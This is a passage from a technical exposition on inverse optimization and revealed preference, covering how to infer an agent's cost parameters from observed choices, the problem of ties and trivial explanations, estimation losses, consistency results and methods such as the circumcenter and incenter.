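With the simplex, one action seems to identify the parameter only because the ban on negative weights excludes all of the cone except its edge, as with (8,0) in the two-method example. This edge also explains the choice poorly. If θ = (1,0), the cost is x₁, so (0,0) ties with (0,−1), (0,−2) and every other point below it. The parameters inside the cone, which the simplex excludes, make (0,0) the only best action.

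Restricting the weights to the simplex fixes their scale, which is harmless, but it also rules out negative weights. That is a claim about the agent, and the observer needs a separate reason to believe it.

Another objection to normalisation is that nonzero parameters can also make the agent completely indifferent. When the job takes exactly four hours, for example, every split has a burden of 2 at t = 1/2, so that value satisfies the normalisation but explains any choice. The same happens if the cost includes a term that doesn't depend on the action, such as the drive to work, and all the weight falls on that term. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues therefore also make an assumption about the known terms to rule out costs that vanish whatever the agent does.

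*Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization* gives a less obvious example, in which the agent steers a point along a line. Let x be the point's position, v its velocity, and −2xv the cost per unit of time. Since 2xv is the rate at which x² changes, the total cost is the square of the starting position minus the square of the final one. If both positions are fixed, every route between them has the same total cost. An observer could easily overlook this, because the formula looks like a real preference about position and velocity.

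### Requiring a strict preference

Requiring a strict explanation rules out all these cases, because if there are at least two feasible actions, a parameter that ties them all can't make one of them the only best action.

However, an optimisation problem with strict inequalities may have no solution. Suppose the observer guesses t = 0.7, sees (3,1), and wants the nearest strict explanation. The candidates lie between 1/4 and 1/2, with 1/2 excluded, so none of them is nearest to 0.7, because there is always another candidate closer to 1/2.

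A natural remedy is to require every alternative to cost more than the observed action by at least a fixed margin. This can work for discrete choices. For example, if each task on a list has a positive whole-number burden and the agent is free to skip them all, every alternative to doing nothing costs at least 1 more. A fixed margin can't work if actions vary continuously. For any t between 1/4 and 1/2, the split (2.99, 1.01) costs at most 0.005 more than (3,1), and the difference is even smaller for closer splits.

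Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues therefore make the margin proportional to distance, so that an alternative twice as far from the observed action needs twice the margin. They look for the shortest θ that satisfies

θ·(z − x) ≥ ‖z − x‖ for every feasible z,

where ‖z − x‖ is the distance from z to x. (This is the version for linear costs.) Zero fails this test because it makes every left-hand side zero. The observer no longer needs a separate normalisation, and the problem is convex, which avoids the difficulty with the sphere.

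With the burdens still summing to one, requiring a margin shrinks the consistent set. Suppose each alternative to (3,1) must cost at least 0.1 more per hour of distance. The comparison with (6,0) then requires (4t − 1)/√10 ≥ 0.1, and the comparison with (0,4) requires (1 − 2t)/√2 ≥ 0.1. Both hold for t from about 0.33 to 0.43. With a margin of 0.2, no value of t satisfies both.

The size of the margin is therefore an assumption about how strongly the agent prefers the chosen action, and a single choice isn't enough to test it. Margins also help when learning from a sequence of choices, but the assumption still has to be true of the agent.

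Curved costs need a different kind of margin. Suppose a person's favourite temperature is 72 degrees and the cost of a setting x is (x − 72)². A setting of 72.1 adds only 0.01 to the cost, and the extra cost per degree shrinks towards zero as the setting approaches 72. Although 72 is the only best setting, no margin proportional to distance can hold, but one proportional to the squared distance works.

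A more basic objection to strictness is that it rules out rational agents. Someone with t = 1/2 may choose (1.5, 2.5), or choose (3,1) on one day and (0,4) on the next. These choices are rational and reveal t exactly, yet they have no strict explanation. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues use a "unique minimizer" condition to prove one property of their method. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong and fails for many problems, but they found that the method predicts well without it.

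### Adding a tie-breaking rule

The observer can specify how the agent breaks ties instead of prohibiting them. The hypothesis is then a parameter and a tie-breaking rule, and it explains an action only if the rule selects that action.

For example, suppose that among equally good splits the agent takes the one with the most hours of method 1, and if several remain, the one with the fewest hours of method 2. If both burdens are zero, the agent must now choose (8,0), so seeing (3,1) refutes the zero parameter. The rule also settles the boundary values:

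| Observed split | Values of t that explain it |
|---|---|
| (8,0) | 0 only |
| (6,0) | above 0, up to 1/4 |
| (3,1) | above 1/4, up to 1/2 |
| (0,4) | above 1/2, up to 1 |

With a tie-breaking rule, each value of t predicts exactly one split, but the observer has to know the rule. An agent who favours method 1 in every tie has a kind of secondary preference, which is as hidden from the observer as t itself. A wrong rule does little harm if ties are rare, since it only moves the endpoints from one interval to the next. But at θ = 0, the prediction depends on the rule alone.

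The agent could also break ties at random, choosing each tied action with equal probability. Then θ = 0 makes every feasible split equally likely, so a hundred choices of (3,1) in a row would be strong evidence against it.

### Consumers who want more

Economists face the same problem when they infer a shopper's utility from purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function rationalises every record of purchases, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles might buy any of them. Economists solve this by assuming that consumers prefer more to less, not by fixing the scale of utility.

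The weakest version of this assumption is local non-satiation, which requires that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the consumer likes better. It rules out constant utility and implies that a consumer who buys one bundle when another was strictly cheaper strictly prefers the first. If the two were equally good, the consumer could have afforded a bundle close to the cheaper one that was better than both.

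For example, suppose a shop sells rice and beans by weight:

- On Monday rice costs 2 a kilo and beans cost 1, and the shopper spends 4 on two kilos of rice.
- On Tuesday rice costs 1 and beans cost 2, and the shopper spends 4 on two kilos of beans.

On Monday the two kilos of beans would have cost only 2, so the shopper strictly prefers the rice. On Tuesday the two kilos of rice would have cost only 2, so the shopper strictly prefers the beans. No consumer who always wants a little more of something could have made both purchases.

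The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles of any length. One bundle is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought the first when the second cost the same or less, and strictly revealed preferred if the second cost less. Under GARP, if a chain of revealed preferences leads from bundle x to bundle y, then y is not strictly revealed preferred to x.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this is all one can test. For any finite record of purchases, the following are equivalent:

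- Some locally non-satiated preference explains the record.
- The record satisfies GARP.
- There are numbers Uₖ and λₖ > 0, one pair for each purchase, such that Uⱼ ≤ Uₖ + λₖpₖ·(xⱼ − xₖ) for all j and k, where xₖ is the k-th bundle and pₖ are its prices.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains the record.

The inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers Uₖ and λₖ, so a linear program can check whether they have a solution. Any solution gives a utility function whose value at x is the smallest of Uₖ + λₖpₖ·(x − xₖ) over all the purchases.

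Suppose the shopper had instead bought four kilos of beans on Monday and four kilos of rice on Tuesday, again spending 4 each time. Neither bundle was affordable on the other day, so GARP holds. We can take Uₖ = 4 and λₖ = 1 for both purchases, and the utility of r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans is then the smaller of 2r + b and r + 2b. On Monday the budget limits 2r + b to 4, so no affordable bundle has a utility above 4. Four kilos of beans have a utility of 4, but so do one kilo of rice and two kilos of beans, which also cost 4, so Afriat's utility function explains Monday's purchase only weakly.

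GARP permits ties because it prohibits a cycle only if one of its links is strict. Suppose rice and beans both cost 1 a kilo, and a shopper buys three kilos of rice and one of beans one week, then one of rice and three of beans the next. Each bundle is revealed preferred to the other, but both cost 4, so neither preference is strict and GARP holds. A shopper who cares only about total weight would be indifferent between them.

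This record violates the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP). Under SARP, a purchase counts as a strict preference over every other affordable bundle, including those that cost the same, and these preferences must not form a cycle. A record satisfies SARP if and only if some continuous, strictly concave and strictly increasing utility function explains it, a theorem that Dziewulski and colleagues trace to papers from 1991 and 2005. Such a function has a single best bundle for every budget. The record of four kilos of beans and then four kilos of rice satisfies SARP, so it has a strict explanation as well as the weak one from Afriat's construction.

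Assuming that a consumer prefers more to less restricts their choices less if goods come only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a consumer who buys one unit of good 1 when it costs 3 and good 2 costs 2, and one unit of good 2 when the prices are swapped. These choices violate GARP, but a consumer who cares only about the number of items might make them, since a budget of 3 buys only one item either time. Choosing the cheaper good would save 1, but the consumer would have nothing to spend it on. GARP applies again once the consumer can spend the change on another good that is divisible, even if the observer never sees that good.

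Marcel Richter proposed a stricter test in 1966. The observer sees all the options the consumer finds acceptable, and a preference explains them only if they are exactly the best options under that preference. Constant utility would then explain only a consumer who accepts everything. But a record of purchases doesn't show what else the consumer would have accepted.

### Scoring a parameter by its best or worst action

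An observer may also want to score parameters by how far their predictions are from the observed action. This is a bilevel problem, with the observer as the leader and a model of the agent as the follower. If the follower's best response isn't unique, the score is ambiguous. Stein and Zemkoho (2026), in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, describe the two usual ways to resolve this. The optimistic approach assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the pessimistic approach assumes that it breaks them against the leader. The optimistic score is therefore the distance from the observed action to the nearest member of the argmin set, and the pessimistic score is the distance to the farthest.

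Suppose the agent chooses x between 0 and 1 to minimise θx, and the observer sees x = 0.5.

| θ | Optimal actions | Optimistic score | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| negative | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| zero | everything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

θ = 0 fits perfectly under the optimistic score but no better than any other parameter under the pessimistic score. For example, if the observed action is 0.2, the pessimistic score is 0.8 for θ = 0 and 0.2 for any positive θ.

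These scores correspond to the two standards of explanation. The optimistic score is zero when the observed action is in the argmin set, and the pessimistic score is zero only when the observed action is the only one in that set. The optimistic score is the decision loss, one of the losses that observers use to estimate θ from noisy choices.

Researchers also use weighted averages of the two, which Stein and Zemkoho call partial cooperation, but averaging doesn't reliably solve the problem. When the observed action is 0.5, θ = 0 has the best average score however little weight the optimistic score gets. When the observed action is 0.2, θ = 0 has the best average score only if that weight is above three-quarters.

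Like strict explanation, the pessimistic score can leave the observer without a best parameter. Suppose the observed action is 0.2 and the observer prefers small parameters, and so minimises the pessimistic score plus the absolute value of θ. For positive θ, this total is 0.2 + θ, which approaches 0.2 as θ shrinks, but at θ = 0 it jumps to 0.8. The optimistic version usually has a solution, because the argmin set is upper hemicontinuous. Pessimistic problems are also reputed to be hard to compute. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) counts the search for the worst tied action as, in effect, a third level. Stein and Zemkoho argue that these problems may be much more tractable than people thought. Their reformulation avoids two features that make the usual ones difficult, and it did well in preliminary experiments.

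The choice between the two scores has become standard in a neighbouring field, where a forecaster predicts costs and a solver picks the best action for them. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define the loss as the extra true cost of that action compared with the best one. They point out that if the loss could use any tied action, a forecaster could always predict zero, which makes every action optimal, and always have zero loss. They therefore assume that the solver picks the worst of the tied actions. In their example, the action lies between −1/2 and 1/2 and the true cost per unit is either 1 or −1. Predicting the right sign gives a loss of 0, while predicting zero gives a loss of 1, the same as predicting the wrong sign.

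Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan still used this convention in 2026, in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, "to incentivize non-trivial solutions". However, it can give a correct prediction a higher loss than a wrong one. Elmachtoub and Grigas consider a cost that is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Predicting the true mean, 0, gives an average loss of about 0.80, because the solver is assumed to pick the worse end of the interval every time. Predicting 1, which is wrong, gives an average loss of about 0.40, because the solver then always picks the same end, which is the better end half the time.

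## Estimating the parameter from noisy or imperfect choices

With real records, the consistent set is often empty. Suppose an agent chooses x between 0 and 10 to minimise x² − (θ + u)x, where the observer knows u and wants to find θ. The best action is (θ + u)/2, or 10 if that is smaller. If θ = 10 and u = 0, the agent chooses 5. If the observer's instrument always reads one unit too high or too low, the records show 4 on some days and 6 on others. A record of 4 implies θ = 8 and a record of 6 implies θ = 12, so no θ fits both.

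The example comes from Aswani and colleagues. When no parameter fits the choices exactly, the observer must find the one that comes closest, and the answer depends on how the observer measures closeness.

### Four measures of misfit

**KKT residuals.** At an optimal action, the gradient of the cost is a combination of the normals of the binding constraints, with nonnegative weights. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, allow this condition to fail slightly. For a record y, a candidate θ and weights λᵢ ≥ 0 on all the constraints, the residuals are

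stationarity: ∇f(y, u, θ) − Σ λᵢaᵢ

complementary slackness: λᵢ(aᵢ·y − bᵢ), for each constraint i.

The observer chooses θ, and a separate set of weights for each record, to make the residuals as small as possible, for instance by minimising the sum of their squares. The observer knows y, so if the cost is linear in θ, the residuals are linear in all the unknowns. The problem is then convex, and ordinary software can solve it quickly.

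In one test, Keshavarz and colleagues simulated a shopper who bought five products at 200 different sets of prices. They fitted a quadratic utility function, although the true one was not quadratic, and the relative error on new data was 6 per cent. In another, they fitted a simple controller to the behaviour of a more elaborate one. The simple controller's average cost was 173.4, against 173.0 for the original. The data in both tests had no measurement error, so they show only that the method can work when the assumed cost function has the wrong form.

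**Variational-inequality residuals.** If the cost is convex, x is optimal when no move towards another feasible action z would start to lower the cost:

∇f(x, u, θ)·(z − x) ≥ 0 for every feasible z.

This condition is a variational inequality. In *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium Using Inverse Optimization*, Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013) replace the zero with −ε and look for the θ that requires the smallest values of ε across the records. They developed the method for systems in which many agents optimise at once, such as firms competing on price or drivers on congested roads.

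**Suboptimality loss.** This is the amount by which the recorded action costs more than the best one, according to the candidate parameter:

f(y, u, θ) − V(u, θ),

where V is the lowest cost. For example, the split (4,4) in the two-method example has a burden of 4, while the best split at t = 0.3 has a burden of 1.6, so the loss is 2.4. When costs are linear and the record is feasible, the suboptimality loss equals the variational-inequality residual, and Chan and colleagues show that the observer can minimise it with a linear program. The loss is in units of the candidate's own cost, so halving every weight halves the loss, and the observer needs a normalisation.

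*Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) introduced this loss as part of a method that guards against unrepresentative records. The method minimises the worst average loss over a set of plausible distributions, rather than the average loss over the records. With the suboptimality loss, this problem is convex or has a safe convex approximation. In the paper's simulations, the method often predicted new choices better than earlier methods did.

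**Decision loss.** The last measure compares actions rather than costs. It is the distance from the recorded action to the nearest action in S(u, θ). Aswani and colleagues square this distance before averaging. The distance has the same units as the action, such as hours or degrees, so rescaling θ does not change it.

### What each method finds with unlimited data

Suppose the agent from the start of this section still has θ = 10, but u is 0 half the time and 20 the other half. When u = 20, the agent would choose 15, but the limit is 10, so it chooses 10. The instrument again errs by +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the records are 4 and 6 when u = 0, and 9 and 11 when u = 20. The table gives each record's loss at the true parameter, using squared residuals. It also gives the estimate each method would reach with unlimited data if θ must lie between 0 and 10.

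| Record | KKT | Variational inequality | Suboptimality | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, with u = 0 | 3.9 | 144 | 1 | 1 |
| 6, with u = 0 | 3.9 | 144 | 1 | 1 |
| 9, with u = 20 | 72 | 144 | 11 | 1 |
| 11, with u = 20 | 32 | 0 | −9 | 1 |
| **Estimate of θ** | 6.59 | 9.84 | 10 | 10 |

Aswani and colleagues use this example to prove that the two residual methods can converge to the wrong value. From the u = 0 records alone, both methods would find θ = 10, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The bias comes entirely from the records at u = 20, which contain no information about θ because an agent with any θ between 0 and 10 would choose 10 in that context.

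An exact record of 10 would not affect the estimate, because the limit would bind, its weight could take any value, and the residuals would be zero for every θ. But a record of 9 looks like the choice of an agent who stopped short of the limit for no reason, and the larger θ is, the more wasteful that choice seems. For θ above 2, the KKT losses of the records 9 and 11 are (θ + 2)²/2 and (θ − 2)²/2. Their sum is θ² + 4, which falls as θ falls. For the variational inequality, the record of 9 contributes (θ + 2)² and the record of 11 contributes nothing. This also favours a lower θ, but the u = 0 records have much larger weights than in the KKT method, so the estimate falls only to 9.84.

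The suboptimality loss gives the right answer here only because the terms in θ cancel. The loss is 1 + θ for the record of 9 and 1 − θ for the record of 11, which is negative because breaking the limit would have benefited the agent. Chan and colleagues define the loss as an absolute value, so the terms don't cancel and the estimate is 8. Even with negative values allowed, the loss is biased if θ multiplies a curved term. In the air-conditioning example, the cost includes θ₁(x − 76)², so errors with variance s² add θ₁s² to the average loss, which favours a small θ₁.

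### Consistent predictions and consistent estimates

Statisticians distinguish two goals an observer might have with unlimited data. Let Q(θ) be the expected squared decision loss, which is the average squared distance between the choices predicted using θ and the recorded choices.

- An estimate is **risk consistent** if Q(estimate) converges to the lowest value of Q that any allowed parameter achieves.
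- An estimate is **estimation consistent** if it converges to the true parameter θ₀.

Risk consistency makes sense even if the form of the cost is wrong, because it requires only the best predictions that the form allows. Estimation consistency requires that a true parameter exists and that the data identify it. If Q is continuous, an estimate that converges to the true parameter is also risk consistent. The converse fails whenever several parameters predict equally well, as all values of t between 1/4 and 1/2 do in the two-method example.

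To see why the decision loss can recover the true parameter, write the record as y = x₀ + w, where x₀ is the agent's action and w is an error that has mean zero and doesn't depend on the context. If θ predicts a single action x in each context, then

Q(θ) = E‖x₀ − x‖² + E‖w‖².

The cross term vanishes because w averages to zero for all values of x₀ and x. The second term is the same for every θ, and the first is zero only if θ predicts the agent's action in almost every context. Under the identifiability condition of Aswani and colleagues, only θ₀ does this. They prove that minimising the average decision loss is then estimation consistent, provided that the forward problem is convex, the feasible set is bounded and has a non-empty interior, and the set of allowed parameters is closed and bounded.

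In one of their simulations, an agent chooses x between −1 and 1 to minimise (θ + u)x, with a true θ of 1. After 1,000 noisy records, the average error in θ was 0.0009 with the decision loss, 0.48 with the variational inequality and 0.82 with KKT residuals. Linear problems are hard for the residual methods because the agent's optimal choice is almost always at a limit of the allowed range.

With few records, a biased method can predict better than a consistent one, because consistency only describes what happens as the number of records grows without limit. In another simulation, Aswani and colleagues generated choices from one quadratic cost and fitted a second with the wrong curvature. With 10, 30 and 50 records, KKT residuals gave lower prediction errors than the decision loss. The two were level at 100 records, and at 1,000 the error was 0.0017 with the decision loss and 0.0132 with KKT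 residuals.

With the residual methods, measurement error also inflates the estimate of the agent's tolerance for suboptimal actions. *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (Aswani, 2017) considers an agent who wants to minimise x² but accepts any action between −1 and 1, where x² is within 1 of its minimum. The agent's tolerance is therefore 1. The observer measures each action with an error of up to r in either direction. With enough data, both residual methods estimate the tolerance at more than r/3, so errors of up to 30 would make it seem greater than 10. Aswani's alternative models each record as a near-optimal action plus an error. It can separate tolerance from measurement error, but the observer has to know the range of possible errors in advance.

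### How ties affect the decision loss

The formula for Q relies on θ predicting a single action. When several actions are tied as optimal, the decision loss uses the one nearest to the recorded action. The predicted action then depends on the error w, so the cross term no longer vanishes.

The agent in the earlier example chooses x between 0 and 1 to minimise θx. If the recorded choice is 0.5, the squared decision loss is 0 at θ = 0, because every action is optimal there, and 0.25 at every other θ. A normalisation would exclude θ = 0, but a tie between optimal actions at another, wrong parameter value can also make that value fit better than the true one, however many records there are. For example, t = 1/2 fits better than the true value when the records scatter around (3,1).

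The loss function in this example is lower semicontinuous, so as θ approaches a limit, the loss can jump down at the limit but can't jump up. This is because the argmin set is upper hemicontinuous, which means it can suddenly gain actions at the limit but can't suddenly lose them.

Lower semicontinuity guarantees that a best-fitting parameter exists when the allowed parameters form a closed and bounded set. But the loss need not approach its minimum as the parameter approaches the best-fitting one. In the example, a numerical search that tries θ = 0.001 gets a loss of 0.25, the same as at θ = 1. For the same reason, estimates can converge to the best-fitting parameter while their prediction error stays above the minimum, so risk consistency may fail.

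Aswani and colleagues remove the jump by replacing the argmin set with the set of near-optimal actions, whose objective value is within ε of the minimum. They also let actions break the constraints by up to ε, which makes no difference here. In the example, an action x is near-optimal for a positive θ if θx ≤ ε. With ε = 0.01 and a recorded action of 0.5, the loss is 0 for θ between −0.02 and 0.02, then rises continuously to 0.16 at θ = ±0.1 and 0.24 at θ = ±1. As ε shrinks to zero, the best-fitting parameters approach those of the original problem.

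For a fixed ε, Aswani and colleagues prove a weak form of risk consistency, in which both the predictions and their errors are defined using the near-optimal sets. If the cost is strictly convex, no two actions tie for optimal, so smoothing is unnecessary and they prove ordinary risk consistency with ε = 0. In the example, θ = 0 still fits best after smoothing because its loss is still zero.

Ties are a particular problem when all the records come from the same linear problem. Chan and colleagues explain that a best-fitting θ is then the normal of one of the constraints, so small changes in the data can cause large changes in the estimate. For example, suppose the observer of the two-method job has a single record, (3.1, 1.2). The nearest optimal split is on the edge from (3,1) to (0,4), so the estimate is t = 1/2. If the record were (3.2, 1.1), the nearest optimal split would be on the edge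 from (6,0) to (3,1), and the estimate would be t = 1/4. The agent's own t is probably neither value. In 2022, Gupta and Zhang proposed measuring the distance only to optimal corners. Both records then lead to (3,1), and the observer recovers the whole interval from 1/4 to 1/2.

### Why the best fit is hard to compute

When the records are exact and the agent's objective is linear in θ, finding a consistent parameter for a convex forward problem takes polynomial time. Aswani and colleagues prove that minimising the decision loss is NP-hard when the records are noisy, even if the agent's own problem is trivial.

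In their proof, each context corresponds to a cell (i, j, k) in a three-dimensional table of numbers, and the hidden parameter consists of three lists, a, b and c. The agent minimises (x − aᵢbⱼcₖ)², so the best action is aᵢbⱼcₖ. The recorded action for each context is the number in its cell. To minimise the average squared decision loss, the observer must find the three lists whose products come closest to the whole table. This is the problem of finding the best rank-one approximation to a tensor, which Hillar and Lim proved NP-hard in 2013.

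Estimating θ is sometimes easy. If the agent's best action is θ + u, for example, the best estimate is the average of y − u. For problems with up to about five parameters, Aswani and colleagues recommend a grid search. For any fixed θ, finding the near-optimal action closest to each record is a convex problem, so they solve it for every θ on the grid and keep the θ with the lowest loss. With five parameters, a grid with 100 values for each has ten billion points, so in practice the grid would have to be coarse.

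Their second method can handle more parameters. It first estimates the agent's action in each context by averaging the records from similar contexts, which removes most of the noise. Then it finds the θ that minimises the suboptimality of these averages, which is a convex problem. Measuring suboptimality is safe at this stage because the averages converge to the agent's true actions. The method requires a strictly convex cost that is linear in θ, and constraints that don't depend on θ. In a simulation with 100 parameters and 1,000 records, its average error was 2.7, compared with 8.2 for the variational inequality and 17.8 for KKT residuals. However, Aswani and colleagues expect the averaging to make this method need more records than the grid for the same accuracy.

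### A thermostat in Berkeley

Aswani and colleagues also compared the methods on real choices. Their data were 15,500 records of the outside temperature and the setting of one thermostat in a university building in Berkeley, where occupants could change the setting through a web application. They set aside 14,500 records at random for testing and estimated the two parameters of the air-conditioning cost from between 10 and 1,000 of the rest. They repeated this 100 times.

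| Method | Test error with 10 records | Test error with 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Decision loss | 1.37 | 1.31 |
| KKT residuals | 2.24 | 2.22 |
| Variational inequality | 2.30 | 2.21 |

The errors are in squared degrees Fahrenheit, so a typical error was about 1.1 degrees with the decision loss and 1.5 degrees with the other two methods. The decision loss gave smaller errors with 10 records than the other methods did with 1,000, so more data would not have made the other methods as accurate.

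This comparison somewhat favours the decision loss, because the test error is the average squared decision loss. That measure is reasonable if the aim is to predict settings. But nobody knows the occupants' true parameters, so the study can't show which method estimated them best. And because Aswani and colleagues split the records at random, the test doesn't show how well the model would predict a season missing from the training data.

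### Many records of a single choice

If an agent repeats one choice in one context, the observer can use a simpler method. The usual approach looks for a separate optimal action near each record, so the problem grows with the number of records. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* assumes instead that all the records are noisy measurements of the same action. With squared distances and linear costs, the method works as follows:

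1. Average the records.
2. Among all actions that are optimal for some allowed parameter, find the one nearest to the average.
3. Report this action, together with every parameter that makes it optimal.

Step 2 needs only the average of the K records, because the sum of their squared distances to an action z is K times the squared distance from the average to z, plus a constant. If the parameters can have any sign and the average lies outside the feasible set, the answer is the feasible action nearest to the average. If the average lies inside, the method compares the nearest points on each face of the set.

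The expected distance between the estimated action ẑ and the true action is at most 2σ/√K, where σ² is the expected squared length of the error in a single record. The true action is one of the candidates in step 2, so ẑ is at least as close to the average as the true action is. By the triangle inequality, ẑ is then at most twice as far from the true action as the average is, and the average's expected distance from the true action is at most σ/√K. For example, if the recorded hours for each method have independent errors with a standard deviation of half an hour, σ is about 0.71, and 200 records reduce the bound to 0.1 hours. In simulations, the actual error was between 0.30 and 0.39 times the bound.

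A small error in the action can still cause a large error in the reported parameters. If the average record for the two-method job is (3.1, 1.2), the estimated split is (2.95, 1.05). This is close to the true split, (3, 1), but it lies partway along an edge, so the method reports only t = 1/2. The method therefore has an optional second stage, which moves the estimate to a nearby corner if that corner fits the records almost as well. In simulations with 10 variables, this stage found the exact corner in 75 per cent of cases with 10 records and in all cases with 1,000. With 50 variables and 10 records, it never found the exact corner.

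Pooling also saves time. For linear problems with 50 variables and 10,000 records, the median run time was 8 milliseconds with squared distances and 8 seconds with absolute distances. The standard formulation, which needs yes-or-no variables for every record, reached its ten-minute limit with 100 records. Problems with quadratic objectives are much harder. With 50 variables and squared distances, the pooled method reached the ten-minute limit in every trial, whatever the number of records.

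The error bound assumes that the errors average to zero. As with the agent who always finishes the job, this can't be true of mistakes that always leave the action feasible, so the average record converges to the wrong point. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* also applies the method to the diets of 243 women with high blood pressure, each with one or two days of records. None of the average diets met the nutritional limits, so the method returned the nearest diet that did, and we can infer little from that diet about what the women were trying to achieve. Where there were two days of records, fitting each day separately gave the same set of binding nutritional limits for only 14 per cent of the women.

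### Agents who choose at random

The decision loss treats errors as distances from a best action. Another approach is to model how often the agent makes each mistake. In the logit model, which Daniel McFadden developed for economics in the 1970s, the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(−β × cost).

The sensitivity β is a positive number that describes how strongly the agent responds to differences in cost. The agent chooses almost at random when β is close to zero and nearly always takes the best action when β is very large.

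In the one-requirement task, method 1 has a burden of a·t and method 2 has a burden of 1 − t. The log-odds of method 1, which are the logarithm of its probability divided by that of method 2, are

β(1 − t) − βat = β[1 − (1 + a)t].

This expression changes smoothly as t passes through a tie. At a = 1.5 and t = 0.4, the methods tie and each has a probability of one half. With β = 2, raising t to 0.41 lowers the probability of method 1 to about 49 per cent, whereas for a perfect optimiser it would fall to zero.

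Because the probabilities vary with t, the agent's mistakes reveal information that perfect choices would hide. Suppose t = 0.4 and β = 2. The log-odds of method 1 are 0.4 at a = 1 and −0.4 at a = 2, which correspond to probabilities of about 60 and 40 per cent. An observer who knows these frequencies has two equations:

β(1 − 2t) = 0.4 and β(1 − 3t) = −0.4.

Subtracting the second from the first gives βt = 0.8. The first equation then gives β = 0.4 + 1.6 = 2, so t = 0.4. A perfect optimiser's choices in the same two contexts would show only that t lies between 1/3 and 1/2. One context would not identify t for the logit agent either, since t = 0.3 with β = 1 also gives log-odds of 0.4 at a = 1. With 100 choices in each of the two contexts, the standard error of the estimated t would be about 0.03.

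The logit model also makes estimation easier when the cost is linear in θ, because the log-likelihood is then a concave function of βθ, with no jumps or misleading local peaks. But the likelihood can be hard to compute, because normalising the probabilities requires a sum over all feasible actions, and a driver in a city may have millions of possible routes.

More seriously, this precision depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes. If the agent instead took the better method 60 per cent of the time, however large the difference in burden, the observed frequencies at a = 1 and a = 2 would be almost unchanged, but t could be anything between 1/3 and 1/2. If the agent responded to the ratio of the burdens instead of their difference, so that the log-odds were proportional to the logarithm of (1 − t)/(at), the same frequencies would imply t = 0.414. A Bayesian observer's credible region for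 t also depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes.

A third context can help to tell these models apart. At a = 4, the logit agent would choose method 1 12 per cent of the time, the agent who responds to ratios 23 per cent, and the agent whose mistakes don't depend on the burdens 40 per cent. But such tests are limited if the agent's sensitivity, β, can take a different positive value in each context, because every new context then adds an unknown as well as an equation. The observer then learns only which method the agent chooses more often in each context, and after a = 1 and a = 2 that again puts t between 1/3 and 1/2.

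## Choosing one parameter from the consistent set

After an observer has seen the split (3,1), every t between 1/4 and 1/2 fits the record perfectly. The choice among these values still matters because, in the one-requirement task with a = 2, an agent with t = 0.3 uses method 1 and an agent with t = 0.4 uses method 2. An observer can accept any consistent parameter a solver returns, but Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues point out that this treats them all as equally good answers. A reason to prefer one has to come from outside the record, for example from the observer's earlier beliefs or the consequences of a wrong answer.

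### The parameter nearest to a guess

According to Chan and colleagues, the most common rule in the literature is to pick the consistent parameter nearest to a guess, as Ahuja and Orlin did. This makes sense when the guess is informative, such as a planner's measured travel times, and it takes little computation for linear problems.

The weakness is that the fitted parameter may not predict the choice it was fitted to. As in the cutting-plane example, an observer who guesses t = 0.7 and then sees (3,1) ends up at t = 1/2, where (0,4) is just as good.

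If the guess lies outside the consistent set, the nearest consistent parameter is on the set's border, because any interior point could be moved slightly towards the guess without leaving the set. With linear costs, the border is where some inequality θ·(z − x) ≥ 0 holds with equality, which means that z ties with x. The exception is a border that comes from a restriction on θ itself, such as a ban on negative burdens. If the guess lies inside the set, the rule returns the guess.

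Minimising the decision loss in a linear problem can have the same effect because at least one best-fitting parameter is the normal of a constraint, as *Quantile Inverse Optimization* (2019) also notes.

One remedy is to keep the guess but require a margin, which Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues allow in a general version of their method. With a margin of 0.1 per hour of distance, the guess of 0.7 leads to about 0.43 instead of 0.5.

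### The circumcenter: limiting the worst case

Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, choose a parameter by asking how much harm it could do. The observer will act on θ in some new context, and the true parameter φ could be anything in the consistent set C. They recommend the circumcenter, which minimises the largest angle to any consistent parameter:

circumcenter = the θ that minimises max { angle(θ, φ) : φ in C }.

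Only nonzero parameters are considered here. The angle between θ and φ determines how large the agent's loss can be. Suppose costs are linear, φ has length one, and no two feasible actions are more than one unit apart. Let d be the action that is best for θ minus the action that is truly best. The first action costs no more than the second under θ, so θ·d ≤ 0. The agent's loss is φ·d. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the loss is at most the sine of the angle, and it is largest when d has length one and is perpendicular to θ. At 90 degrees or more, the loss can reach 1. Minimising the largest angle therefore minimises the largest possible loss.

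For the split (3,1), the consistent cone lies between the directions (1,3) and (1,1), which are 26.6 degrees apart. The circumcenter is the direction halfway between them, t = 0.38, and acting on it gives a worst-case loss of sin 13.3° = 0.23. Acting on t = 1/2 could give a loss of up to 0.45. Besbes and colleagues also prove that for any given angle there are consistent sets on which no method of choosing actions can guarantee a smaller loss than the circumcenter does.

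The guarantee covers every possible future context, including those an opponent might design to exploit the observer's error, but most contexts are milder. The circumcenter can also be hard to compute. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove that even finding the largest angle from a given θ is NP-hard in general, because it requires maximising a quadratic function over a polytope. If the records are inconsistent, the consistent set is empty and has no circumcenter.

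### The incenter: staying away from the border

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues instead look for the consistent parameter that is furthest from the border:

incenter = the θ that maximises min { angle(θ, φ) : φ not in the interior of C }.

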